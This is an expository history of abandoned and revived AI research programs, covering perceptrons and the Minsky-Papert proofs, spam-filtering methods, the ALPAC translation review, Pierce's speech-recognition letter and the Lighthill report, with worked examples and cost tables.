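# How AI research programs were abandoned and revived, and what evidence moved them

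## What it means for a research program to be abandoned

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have several times abandoned a whole approach and later returned to it. The best-known case is neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples instead of following instructions somebody wrote. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) recounts that computer scientists had largely dropped neural networks by the end of the 1960s and took them up again in the mid-1980s. Many then lost interest again until about 2012. Today neural networks underlie almost all of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes deep learning, the training of large neural networks on very large amounts of data, as the basis of general-purpose AI models.

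Other approaches never regained their following. Expert systems, which apply if-then rules gathered from human specialists, have had no comparable revival since the 1980s. Temporary and permanent abandonment can look much the same while they are happening. A line of work that has produced nothing impressive for five years may be wrong, or it may need faster computers. Funders of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, now face a similar choice over interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks.

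### People and money

A research program is a line of work in which many people spend years pursuing a shared core idea through many methods. In neural network research, the core idea is that intelligence can come from networks of simple units that learn, and the methods are ways of wiring and training those units. A program is abandoned when it loses most of its researchers or its funding, whether or not anyone has refuted the core idea. It is revived when researchers and funding return.

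Both definitions depend on people and money, which one can at least try to count and which are a better guide than mood. The AI group of the ACM, a society of computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. The historian Thomas Haigh cites this growth to dispute popular histories that describe the 1970s as an "AI winter", a time of general retreat. Membership is a rough measure, since grants can shrink while a society grows, but the increase makes it unlikely that researchers were leaving the field in large numbers.

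Whether a program seems abandoned also depends on which researchers are counted. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) uses a database of scientific publications to compare citations of work on neural networks and work on hand-written rules. Neural networks were clearly cited more from the mid-1990s. Yet Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of deep learning, wrote in 2015 that mainstream researchers in computer vision and machine learning had "largely forsaken" an important type of network until 2012. Both can be true, because the database covers every science that used the networks, while the three were writing about two communities. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer, disputes even their narrower claim. He objects in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that such networks had already won a prominent contest in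 2011.

### Three judgments that people confuse

Someone who declares that a program "doesn't work" may mean that a particular method fails, that the core idea is wrong, or that the work is not worth funding now. These claims need different evidence. One careful experiment can show that a method fails. Showing that the core idea is wrong requires an argument that also covers untried methods, and such arguments are rare. Whether to fund the work depends on its price, what else the money could buy, and whether the necessary tools exist, so the right decision can change from one decade to the next even if the idea is no more or less true. Philosophers of science have tried to write general rules for that decision.

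Charles Babbage's analytical engine shows that it can be reasonable to stop funding an idea even when the idea is right. Babbage designed the engine in 1837 as a machine that could, in theory, carry out any computation. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, notes that he never built it, in part because he had difficulty making parts with the right precision. Suitable technology arrived only during the Second World War, when engineers rediscovered several of his ideas a century later. A Victorian patron's refusal to give Babbage more money would have been defensible, but the patron would have been badly wrong to conclude from the same evidence that no machine could ever do general computation. Hooker quotes a line from a television comedy that being too early is the same as being wrong, which is nearly right for somebody with a fixed budget but doesn't help determine whether the idea is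 true.

### One task in three traditions

Most disputes in the history of AI involve symbolic AI, connectionism or statistical learning. A task as small as deciding whether an e-mail is spam is enough to show how they differ.

Symbolic AI builds programs from explicit symbols and rules that people write or check, so applying it to spam means writing rules for identifying spam. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) describes spending about six months doing this. Simple rules worked well at first. Looking only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly caught only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were hard to catch, because each time he made the filter stricter, it blocked more legitimate mail.

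SpamAssassin, a free filter, gives each such rule a score. It adds up the scores of the rules that a message matches and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, 5.0 by default. *Adjusting Rule Scores*, a page of Apache SpamAssassin's documentation, describes a spam message that got through. A run of exclamation marks in the subject line added 0.65, the lack of a plain-text version added 0.32, and three formatting rules added 0.1 each. The total was about 1.3, far below the threshold of 9.0 that a cautious administrator had set. The page recommends searching old mail to see which rules deserve more weight, then raising their scores by hand.

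Statistical learning means fitting a model with adjustable numbers to data and judging it on data it has not seen. Nobody writes down what spam looks like. For his second filter Graham collected about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, and had a program count how often each word appeared in each pile. From the counts it worked out the probability that a message containing a given word is spam: 0.97 for "sex", for example, and 0.99 for "sexy". If *a* and *b* are two such probabilities, and each word counts as a separate piece of evidence, the combined probability is

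*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

For these two words, that comes to 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%. Words typical of ordinary mail lower the result in the same formula. Methods that treat words as separate evidence are called naive Bayes. They work surprisingly well, even though the assumption is plainly unrealistic, since "sex" and "sexy" tend to appear together. The counts also revealed clues that Graham would hardly have thought to write as rules. One of the best was "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page.

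Connectionists hold that networks of simple units that learn can produce or explain intelligence. Each unit is an artificial neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a number called its weight, adds up the results, and sends on a signal if the total passes a threshold. SpamAssassin's scoring is the same sum, with the matched rules as inputs and their scores as weights. Since version 3.0.0, its developers have used a single artificial neuron to learn the default scores. People write the rules and a learning procedure sets the weights, so working software can combine the traditions.

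A full network passes signals through many neurons. Saragih, Simbolon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Traditional Machine Learning Algorithms and LSTM-Based Deep Learning Models*, built a small one for Indonesian e-mail. It turns each word into 64 numbers and feeds the words in order through a layer that keeps a running record of earlier words. A final neuron gives the probability of spam, from 0 to 1. To train the network, the researchers ran labeled messages through it, measured how far each output was from the correct label, and had the program adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program went through the whole collection 30 times. Nobody told the network which words matter, and the finished weights cannot be read as rules.

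A network of this kind also fits adjustable numbers to data, so it belongs to statistical learning as well as to connectionism. In practice, the traditions differ in how much people specify beforehand. Rule writers supply the knowledge itself. Graham supplied a formula and chose to count single words. The builders of a network decide how its units are connected and supply the examples, and training determines which features it uses.

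### What counts as doing better

Saragih and colleagues had 2,585 usable messages. They used 2,068 as training data, the examples that set the weights, and held back 517 as test data, because a program can score perfectly on messages it has already seen by memorizing them. The network classified 503 of the 517 correctly. A support vector machine, a simpler statistical method that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, classified all 517 correctly. That perfect score is somewhat suspicious, because the same method was right 98.74% of the time in validation, and at that rate it would make six or seven mistakes on the test data. Still, the result gives no reason to prefer the network for this job.

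A score also needs a baseline, the simplest existing method that a new method has to beat. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues tested filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Their baseline was no filter, which was right 83.4% of the time because that was the share of legitimate mail. The hand-written keyword patterns in Microsoft's Outlook 2000 reached 91.0%, and naive Bayes reached 96.9%.

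Accuracy, however, gives blocking a job offer the same weight as letting an advertisement through. Androutsopoulos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, counting each blocked legitimate message as nine errors. The totals below are calculated from the percentages they report. For Outlook, they used whichever of two versions of the patterns did better in each comparison.

| Filter | Cost if both kinds of error count as one | Cost if a blocked legitimate message counts as nine |
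|---|---|---|
| No filter | 481 | 481 |
| Outlook keyword patterns | about 261 | about 517 |
| Naive Bayes | about 89 | about 126 |

With the same mail but a higher penalty for mistakes, a user was better off with no filter than with Outlook's rules. Arguments over whether a program has failed often involve a similar, unstated disagreement about how much mistakes should count.

A method can also remain a serious baseline long after most researchers have moved on. Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, sorted news stories by topic with naive Bayes and with a language model of 27 billion parameters. Naive Bayes got 89.1% right and took 0.03 milliseconds per story, while the language model got 89.0% right and took more than 13 seconds. However, naive Bayes had 10,000 labeled examples to learn from and the language model had none. On Amazon product reviews the language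 model won, 97.8% to 88.2%, though those reviews are widely used and were probably in its training data. At the largest scale, companies do use neural networks. Google (2023) describes a neural text component in Gmail's spam filter, and according to Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade*, the component raised spam detection by 38% and cut false alarms by nearly 20%.

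### What changes researchers' minds

Six kinds of evidence recur when researchers or funders give up on a program, or return to one.

- A proof of limits shows mathematically that a certain class of methods cannot do some task, however long anyone works on it.
- In a measured contest, rival systems face the same test data and a measure agreed beforehand ranks them.
- A missed promise is a forecast, often made to a funder, that the program's leaders fail to meet in time.
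- The cost of upkeep rises when each addition to a system forces people to check or rewrite what they built before.
- An input is missing when the program needs computing power, data or a technique that does not yet exist.
- A rival's success can draw people and money away even when nothing has gone wrong in the program they leave.

Most of this evidence concerns a program's methods and funding. Only a proof comes close to testing the core idea, and its conclusion holds only under its assumptions.

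The fair way to judge a decision to abandon a program is by what people knew, or could have found out, when they made it. Because luck also affects results, a program's later success doesn't prove that funders were wrong to drop it or right to keep paying for it. Later histories are an unreliable source for what people knew at the time. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who studied the early controversy over neural networks, found that the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s led to a rewriting of the controversy's official history.

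Spam filtering may have been dismissed on too little evidence. In 1998, *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, proposed a filter that learns from sorted mail. According to figures cited by Androutsopoulos and colleagues, it caught 80.0% of spam, and about one in thirteen of the messages it blocked was legitimate. Four years later, Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocking no legitimate mail, though he tested his filter only on his own correspondence. In an interview with USENIX, an association of computing professionals, he recalled that the earlier filters had worked badly enough to persuade people that filtering itself was not viable. He is not a neutral source, since his version was the one that caught on. If he is right, people concluded too much from the early results. The error rate was a good reason not to let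 the 1998 filter delete mail unread, but results from the first versions of one method did not justify giving up on filtering altogether. By September 2000, a skeptic could also have read the results of Androutsopoulos and colleagues, in which 99% of the messages that naive Bayes blocked were spam, and downloaded the same messages to check.

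## The perceptron and the proof of its limits, 1957 to 1974

Neural networks lost most of their researchers for the first time in the 1960s. Two of the three main American groups had already moved on to other work when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a book of proofs in 1969 that is popularly said to have ended the field. The book's main theorems are correct, but they are too narrow to support that account.

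### A machine that learned from its mistakes

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, described the perceptron in 1957, and his group soon built one, the Mark 1. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for it. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a room-sized machine that took its input from a grid of 400 light sensors. Fixed, randomly placed wires connected the sensors to 512 "association units", each of which received signals from up to 40 sensors and fired if enough of them were on. Connections with adjustable weights ran from these units to eight output units, and an electric motor set each weight by turning a dial.

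Only the last set of connections learned. An output unit fires if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ ≥ *θ*,

where each *x* is 1 if that association unit is on and 0 if it is off, each *w* is a weight, and *θ* is the threshold. To train the unit, somebody shows the machine a picture, compares the output *o* with the correct answer *t*, and changes each weight by

Δ*w*ᵢ = *η*(*t* − *o*)*x*ᵢ,

where *η* is a small fixed step. A correct answer changes nothing. If the unit stayed silent when it should have fired, every weight whose input was on goes up by *η* and the threshold comes down by *η*. If it fired when it should have stayed silent, they move the other way.

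Suppose a unit has weights of 0.2 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 and a step of 0.1, and it should fire when only the first input is on. The sum is 0.2, so the unit does not fire. The rule raises the first weight to 0.3, lowers the threshold to 0.4, and leaves the second weight unchanged. The unit still does not fire, so a second correction raises the first weight to 0.4 and lowers the threshold to 0.3, and the unit then fires.

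Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that if a correct set of weights exists, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. The starting weights and the order of the pictures don't matter, as long as each picture keeps coming back. Minsky later admitted that he had not believed the result at first and admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. The theorem doesn't show whether correct weights exist for a given task, or how long training will take.

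In July 1958, before the Mark 1 existed, ONR and Rosenblatt showed reporters a simulation on an IBM computer. Given squares on the left or right of a field, it identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence". The simulation had learned only to tell two positions apart, and nothing about squares. A perceptron of this kind groups pictures by how much they overlap on the grid, and a square on the left shares no sensors with a square on the right. Olazaran shows that Rosenblatt acknowledged this limit in print from 1958 on. Rosenblatt also complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

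### Four points and no line

A single unit cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each of the four possible inputs puts a condition on the weights:

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < *θ* |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ ≥ *θ* |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ ≥ *θ* |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ < *θ* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2*θ*. Since *θ* is positive, 2*θ* is larger than *θ*, which contradicts the last row.

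The same thing is visible if the four inputs are drawn as the corners of a square. The unit's threshold is a straight line across the drawing, and the unit fires for inputs on one side of it. The two inputs that need a 1 are at diagonally opposite corners, as are the two that need a 0. The diagonals cross at the center of the square, so if a line keeps either pair together on one side, the center is on that side too. The center can't be on both sides, so no line can separate the two pairs.

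Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The new unit fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 1 from each input, and a weight of −2 from the new unit. When one input is on, the sum is 1, so the output unit fires. When both are on, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it doesn't fire.

A person can work out those weights in a few minutes, but getting a machine to find them was difficult. Rosenblatt's rule needs the correct answer for each unit it corrects, and the training examples don't include one for units in the middle of a network.

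Researchers knew all this eight years before the book. In 1961 J. K. Hawkins used XOR as his example in a review of learning machines, which Olazaran quotes. Hawkins warned that the share of functions a single layer can compute becomes vanishingly small as inputs are added. (It can compute 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four.) He wrote that more layers could compute any function, but that no one had found a general way to train the middle ones. Rosenblatt included the same problem in a list of fifteen in his 1962 book. He was most pessimistic there about distinguishing a figure from its background and recognizing abstract relations, which he called "the most baffling impediments" to progress.

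### What the book proved

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) treated the machine as a voting scheme. Each detector answers a yes-or-no question about some of the points in a picture, and an output unit takes a weighted vote. If a detector could look at the whole picture, it could compute the answer by itself, and there would be no limits to prove. So they restricted what each detector may see. In an order-limited perceptron, each detector depends on at most *k* points, while in a diameter-limited one, each detector's points must lie within a circle of fixed size. They then asked which tasks a limited machine can still do as the picture grows.

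A perceptron whose detectors each look at only a few points can test for some surprising properties. A figure is convex unless some point outside it lies on a straight line between two points inside it, so detectors that look at three points are enough to test for convexity. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023), which goes through the theorems one by one, gives another example. The number of dark points, minus the number of pairs of neighboring dark points, plus the number of dark two-by-two squares, equals the number of separate pieces in the figure minus the number of holes. No detector has to look at more than four points to compute this.

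Parity, which is whether the number of dark points is odd or even, is the worst case, because at least one detector has to be connected to every point. Liu's version of the proof starts from the fact that parity doesn't depend on which points are dark, so one can average the weights over every rearrangement of the picture without changing the verdict. The weighted vote then depends only on the number of dark points, *t*, and is a polynomial in *t* whose degree is at most the number of points connected to the largest detector. As *t* goes from 0 to *n*, the total number of points, the verdict has to flip *n* times, which requires a polynomial of degree at least *n*. On the Mark 1's grid, some detector would therefore need wires from all 400 sensors. If each detector just checks whether all its points are dark, the largest weight on that grid must also be at least 2³⁹⁹, a 121-digit number,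 times the gap between the totals for odd and even.

The other famous result concerns connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof for diameter-limited machines needs only four drawings. Each shows three long parallel bars, with a short link at each end joining either the top two bars or the bottom two. The figure is in one piece if the links join different pairs, but if both join the same pair, the remaining bar is loose.

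Let *S* be the weighted vote minus the threshold for the first drawing. No detector covers both ends, so moving the left link adds some amount *a* to *S*, moving the right link adds *b*, and moving both adds *a* + *b*. The first drawing is disconnected, so *S* must not be positive. The next two are connected, so *S* + *a* and *S* + *b* must be positive, which makes *a* and *b* positive too. But then *S* + *a* + *b* is also positive, and the machine classifies the last drawing as connected when it isn't. This is XOR again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

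Minsky and Papert extended the result to order-limited machines. In Liu's reconstruction of the proof, the largest detector must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points. But an ordinary program that works through the picture step by step can test connectedness while storing only two positions at a time.

These proofs don't depend on where the detectors came from, so they also apply to a network that learns its first layer, provided each unit in that layer takes input from only a small part of the picture. They don't apply to deeper networks, which can compute parity by taking the XOR of the points in pairs, then of the results in pairs, and so on. For 400 points this takes nine rounds, and no detector needs more than two inputs.

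Minsky and Papert proved nothing about the question that mattered, whether deeper networks could learn such things. They offered their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, answered Minsky and Papert in a 1970 review of *Perceptrons*. Olazaran treats the review as the official reply of Rosenblatt's side. Block wrote that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can tell by looking, for example, whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. That is a fair defense of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but it does little to show that the perceptron could be a useful machine. His better point was that the single-layer perceptron had only ever been a first step, and its critics had treated it as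 the finished design.

### Three groups and their money

By then Block and Rosenblatt had few colleagues left. The engineer Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff, at Stanford University, had published their own learning rule in 1960, which corrects each weight in proportion to the error in the sum before the threshold applies. They built a machine called Madaline, with up to 1,000 weights, in which several units voted on the answer. Widrow's group also wanted to train a second layer, but he told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile the same rule was working very well in antennas that filtered out jamming. By the mid-1960s Widrow had dropped neural networks to work on antennas and signal filters, and engineers at Bell Laboratories later used the rule to clean up signals and cancel echoes on telephone lines.

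The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), under Charles Rosen, had army funding from 1960 and built the largest machine of the period, Minos, with 6,600 weights. The published tests are limited. In one, Minos had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 kinds. It was still making about five errors per pass after 75 passes through the same slides, when the projector broke. SRI never found a way to train more than one layer. "It was getting harder to do a little more each time," Rosen recalled, and the grant was running out. Around 1965 the group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. The group later built Shakey, a robot that planned its way around a room of blocks.

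Rosenblatt continued his research. His last perceptron project, Tobermory, was meant to see, hear and speak. He died in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

Rosenblatt had never had as much money as symbolic AI. Olazaran cites an estimate that the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's fund for new technology, provided about three quarters of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. ARPA concentrated that money in a few centers of symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research (ONR), told Olazaran that ONR worked with sums of $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to raise more well before *Perceptrons* appeared, because he was offering science and the bigger funders wanted applications.

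Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, remembered it differently. He said Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's 1970 budget, limited its research money to work of direct military relevance. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and a memorial speech is not the best source for sums of money, but neither man blamed the book.

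### Did one book kill the field?

Neural network research had begun to decline before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. *Computers and Thought*, the standard collection of early AI papers, left out neural networks in 1963, describing their progress as "barely discernible". Widrow and SRI had both stopped working on them by about 1966.

This evidence reduces the book's share of the blame more than it reduces Minsky and Papert's. Minsky had been arguing with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s and had set out his main objections in a widely read paper in 1961. He had also been a consultant to SRI, and Rosen told Olazaran that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Other researchers from the period confirmed that the arguments had taken effect by the mid-1960s, well before the book was published.

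Exaggerated publicity, the other common explanation, doesn't explain much. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article on Shakey that quoted Minsky predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article had nothing like the effect people attribute to Rosenblatt's press conference, and Olazaran thinks it helped SRI get funding.

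Minsky and Papert told the story differently as the field's fortunes changed. In 1981, when neural networks still looked dead, Minsky told *The New Yorker* that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before his and Papert's book put a stop to them. He said the book's one fault was that it was too good, because it left students no easy problems to solve.

Neural network research had revived by the time Papert (1988) wrote *One AI or Many?*, and he was more conciliatory. He admitted that there was "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons*, and a wish to stop money going to applications he thought misleading. But he pointed out that more than half the book reports things perceptrons can do, and he compared himself and Minsky to the huntsman who is sent to kill Snow White and brings back a pig's heart instead. In his account, they had asked what perceptrons were good for, and researchers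 who wanted a verdict on every mechanism had taken the answer as a complete rejection.

In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in 2011, Minsky still maintained that networks without internal loops cannot learn to count the objects in a picture, however many layers they have. He said that only a "false rumor" had persuaded people otherwise. The claim about counting is too strong as stated, because a layered network with enough units can compute any yes-or-no function of a picture of fixed size, as Hawkins had pointed out fifty years earlier. The more important question is how fast the network must grow with the size of the picture, and Minsky was right that the book's theorems leave this open for deeper networks.

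### Was it reasonable to stop?

Olazaran's thesis draws on a school of sociology that holds that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, because a determined side can always reinterpret it. On this view, the critics won by gathering resources, chiefly ARPA's money and the digital computer. In a 1996 paper, Olazaran argues that the official reading of the debate, that neural networks had failed and researchers had to give them up, grew out of symbolic AI researchers' need to establish their field as legitimate.

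In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, argued that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. Their evidence included the absence of any specific competing hypothesis, so the abandonment of perceptron research had become an argument for the rival symbolic program.

If technical merit is only ever the outcome of a dispute, as the theory holds, then no finding could show that it was the cause. Yet Olazaran's own interviews suggest a technical cause. Widrow, Rosen and Rosen's colleague Nils Nilsson all told him that they had tried and failed to train a second layer, and Widrow gave this as the main reason he stopped. They had no motive to flatter the critics, since Rosen resented Minsky and Widrow thought the book mostly irrelevant to the networks he had been working on. The obstacle was real, and it explains why people left. Olazaran's account better explains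 what happened next, when people came to treat a result about single-layer machines as common knowledge about all neural networks.

Refusing Rosenblatt a much bigger machine was therefore a sound decision. Progress required a new technique, which more weights of the same kind would not have supplied. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, said that he wasn't sure what more money would have achieved, and that a large machine would have been pointless. It was less justified to conclude that the core idea was wrong, since nobody had shown that, and Minsky and Papert, who published the proofs, had labeled their own opinion as a guess.

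The scant funding left for finding a training rule is harder to defend, because that work didn't need a room full of motors. Papert remarked in 1988 that the networks behind the revival ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He meant it as a jibe, and noted that one of them had needed 2,232 training cycles to learn XOR. If he was right, the 1960s mainly lacked an idea, and a few modest grants to people looking for it would have cost little. Those grants might still have produced nothing. Widrow's group was as able as any and had found no rule, and a funder in 1966 could not have known whether the problem was one idea away from a solution or had no solution at all.

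A few researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Stephen Grossberg in the United States. Much of the work in those years moved away from AI and closer to neuroscience and psychology. Backpropagation, a practical way of training the middle layers, caught on in the 1980s. It generalized the rule that Widrow and Hoff had published in 1960.

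## Government reviews of translation, speech and AI, 1964 to 1976

Most neural network researchers gave up because they were stuck. In machine translation, speech recognition and British AI, funders made the decision to stop, and several published their reasons. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, contributed to two of these decisions. He chaired a government committee on translation, then attacked speech recognition research on his own.

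### Pricing machine translation

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation had spent about ten years funding attempts to use computers to translate foreign texts, mainly Russian science. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under Pierce. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), put the spending so far at $19.8 million.

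ALPAC accepted two reasons for funding the research: it might be good science, or it might soon make translation cheaper or better. Most of the money had been spent for the second reason, so the committee looked first at practical need, and found little. The government spent about $13 million a year in total on translation. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government office that sent work to specialists translating part-time at home, had about 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month.

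The Air Force ran the main working system, in Ohio, where people corrected the computer's output before anyone read it. ALPAC compared it with the alternatives:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine translation, corrected by people | $36 | 109 days |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | not given |
| Air Force contract translators | $33 | about 75 days for an average document |
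| JPRS | $21.60 | 15 days for 50 pages |

The $36 figure for machine translation leaves out overhead and equipment, so the comparison understates the machine's cost. Correcting the text and laying out the pages made up over 70% of the $36, and a faster computer would not have reduced those expenses. In a separate test, 23 translators averaged 8.7 words a minute whether they corrected machine output or translated from scratch. The four fastest lost about a third of their output when they switched to correcting, and the four slowest gained about as much.

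To measure quality, the psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee, had 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian rate translated sentences from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (perfectly clear). The students didn't know which translations came from a machine. The three human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the three machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. On Carroll's scale, a 5 meant a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study.

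That left the option of giving readers the uncorrected output, which cost only $7.63 per 1,000 words. ALPAC worked out the saving over JPRS by charging for the readers' extra time. A reader cost $10 an hour and, by Carroll's results, needed an extra 0.08 hours for each 1,000 words of raw output. With *N* readers, the saving in dollars is

21.60 − 7.63 − (10 × 0.08)*N* = 13.97 − 0.80*N*,

which turns into a loss at 18 readers. One agency routinely printed 175 copies of most translations, and for 175 readers the loss is about $126 per 1,000 words.

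This is the committee's weakest calculation. It counts every copy as a complete reading, although ALPAC worried elsewhere about translations that nobody read. If one recipient in ten had read the document through, the two methods would have cost almost the same. ALPAC also had a second study, in which physics readers were only 21% slower with raw output. With that figure, the break-even point is at least 65 readers. But the same readers' comprehension was 29% lower, which the formula doesn't include. Two attempts to give analysts raw output had already failed, and that is better evidence against it than this calculation.

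### The half of ALPAC's advice that got lost

ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but it did not call the goal impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who agreed that machine translation was useless without correction but was convinced that it would one day be feasible and economical. The committee wanted research to continue "in the name of science", with no promise of better translation in the near future.

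ALPAC recommended funding practical help for human translators, such as a West German system that printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text. In a small trial, translators without the glossary took 66% longer on average. ALPAC also recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which it wanted reviewers to judge purely as science. Before publication, officials at the Academy feared that readers would overlook this recommendation and cut all funding, so they had Pierce request a specific amount for it. He asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year, more than the roughly $2 million a year that had been spent on machine translation.

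The fear was reasonable. Titus (1967) wrote that machine translation, "a scant twelve years old", had received so much bad publicity that its future was uncertain. In a news report for *Science*, Nelson (1967) wrote that only a few American institutions still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA.

ALPAC can't have caused all of that decline. According to its own accounts, Air Force support fell from $2.0 million in 1964 to $0.7 million in 1965, before the report came out, and the CIA's last listed grant to Georgetown ended in March 1963. The translation company Pangeanic says in *alpac report* that ALPAC's impact has been exaggerated in some respects, and points to work that continued afterwards at Wayne State University.

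The arguments for and against ALPAC have changed little since Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, reviewed the report on its thirtieth anniversary. Its defenders say that the translations were poor, that the results didn't justify the spending, and that the committee was right to ask for translators' aids and basic research. Its critics reply that the committee considered only the needs of American government agencies and overlooked business. The committee had evidence to support the critics, since it described the European Coal and Steel Community, which had to translate among four official languages, but it drew no conclusion about demand outside Washington. Still, three American agencies had asked about their own spending, and the evidence on that question was good. Systems that learned from large collections of translated text later succeeded, but none were available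 in 1966.

### Pierce's letter

In 1969 Pierce published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. This time he reported no measurements. Furui (2015) summarizes his argument in a Japanese retrospective of the same title. Pierce argued that people hear very little of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. A machine that types whatever anybody says would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English.

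Pierce also rudely compared most people in the field to "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers", and complained that they accumulated experiences without doing experiments.

Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research. According to Furui, the work resumed some years later, when the Japanese telephone company NTT sent over the researcher Fumitada Itakura. *Speech Recognition Research At AT&T Bell Laboratories* (1989) reports that the laboratories were by then studying systems that recognized single spoken words to route calls.

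Pierce was right about how people listen, and his conclusion holds for a machine that must follow any conversation. But someone ordering a train ticket can say only a limited number of sensible things, and programmers can specify them in advance. Pierce accepted that machines got about 95% of words right with a small vocabulary and a few speakers, but he saw no profitable use for them. That judgment about the market in 1969 was a weak reason for a telephone company to stop looking into speech recognition.

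### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of grant applications in AI, and the group at Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer, the PDP-10. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid flow, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with four responses as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

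Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called "building robots", was meant to connect the other two and included programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks. He approved of A and C, though he found their progress disappointing, and he thought B was failing. On translation he relied on ALPAC, and he said nothing since had shaken its conclusion. He called the money spent on recognizing ordinary speech "wholly wasted".

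He gave one general cause for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. As a problem grows, the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large for any computer to check. Suppose a program plans by trying sequences of actions, with ten possible actions at each step. There are 10¹⁰ ten-step plans, and a machine that checks a million plans a second gets through them in under three hours. There are 10²⁰ twenty-step plans, and the same machine needs about three million years. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time.

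The arithmetic is right, but only for blind search. If the program has a rule of thumb, which AI researchers call a heuristic, that reduces the ten choices at each step to two, there are only 2²⁰ plans of twenty steps, about a million, and the search takes one second. John McCarthy of Stanford, who had given artificial intelligence its name, made this reply. He wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and that heuristics are meant to reduce it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics.

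Lighthill noticed that programs did well only when people gave them detailed knowledge of one subject. His example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He counted this against AI, reasoning that the intelligence came from people. The observation was sound, and it became the basis of the expert systems that companies bought in the next decade.

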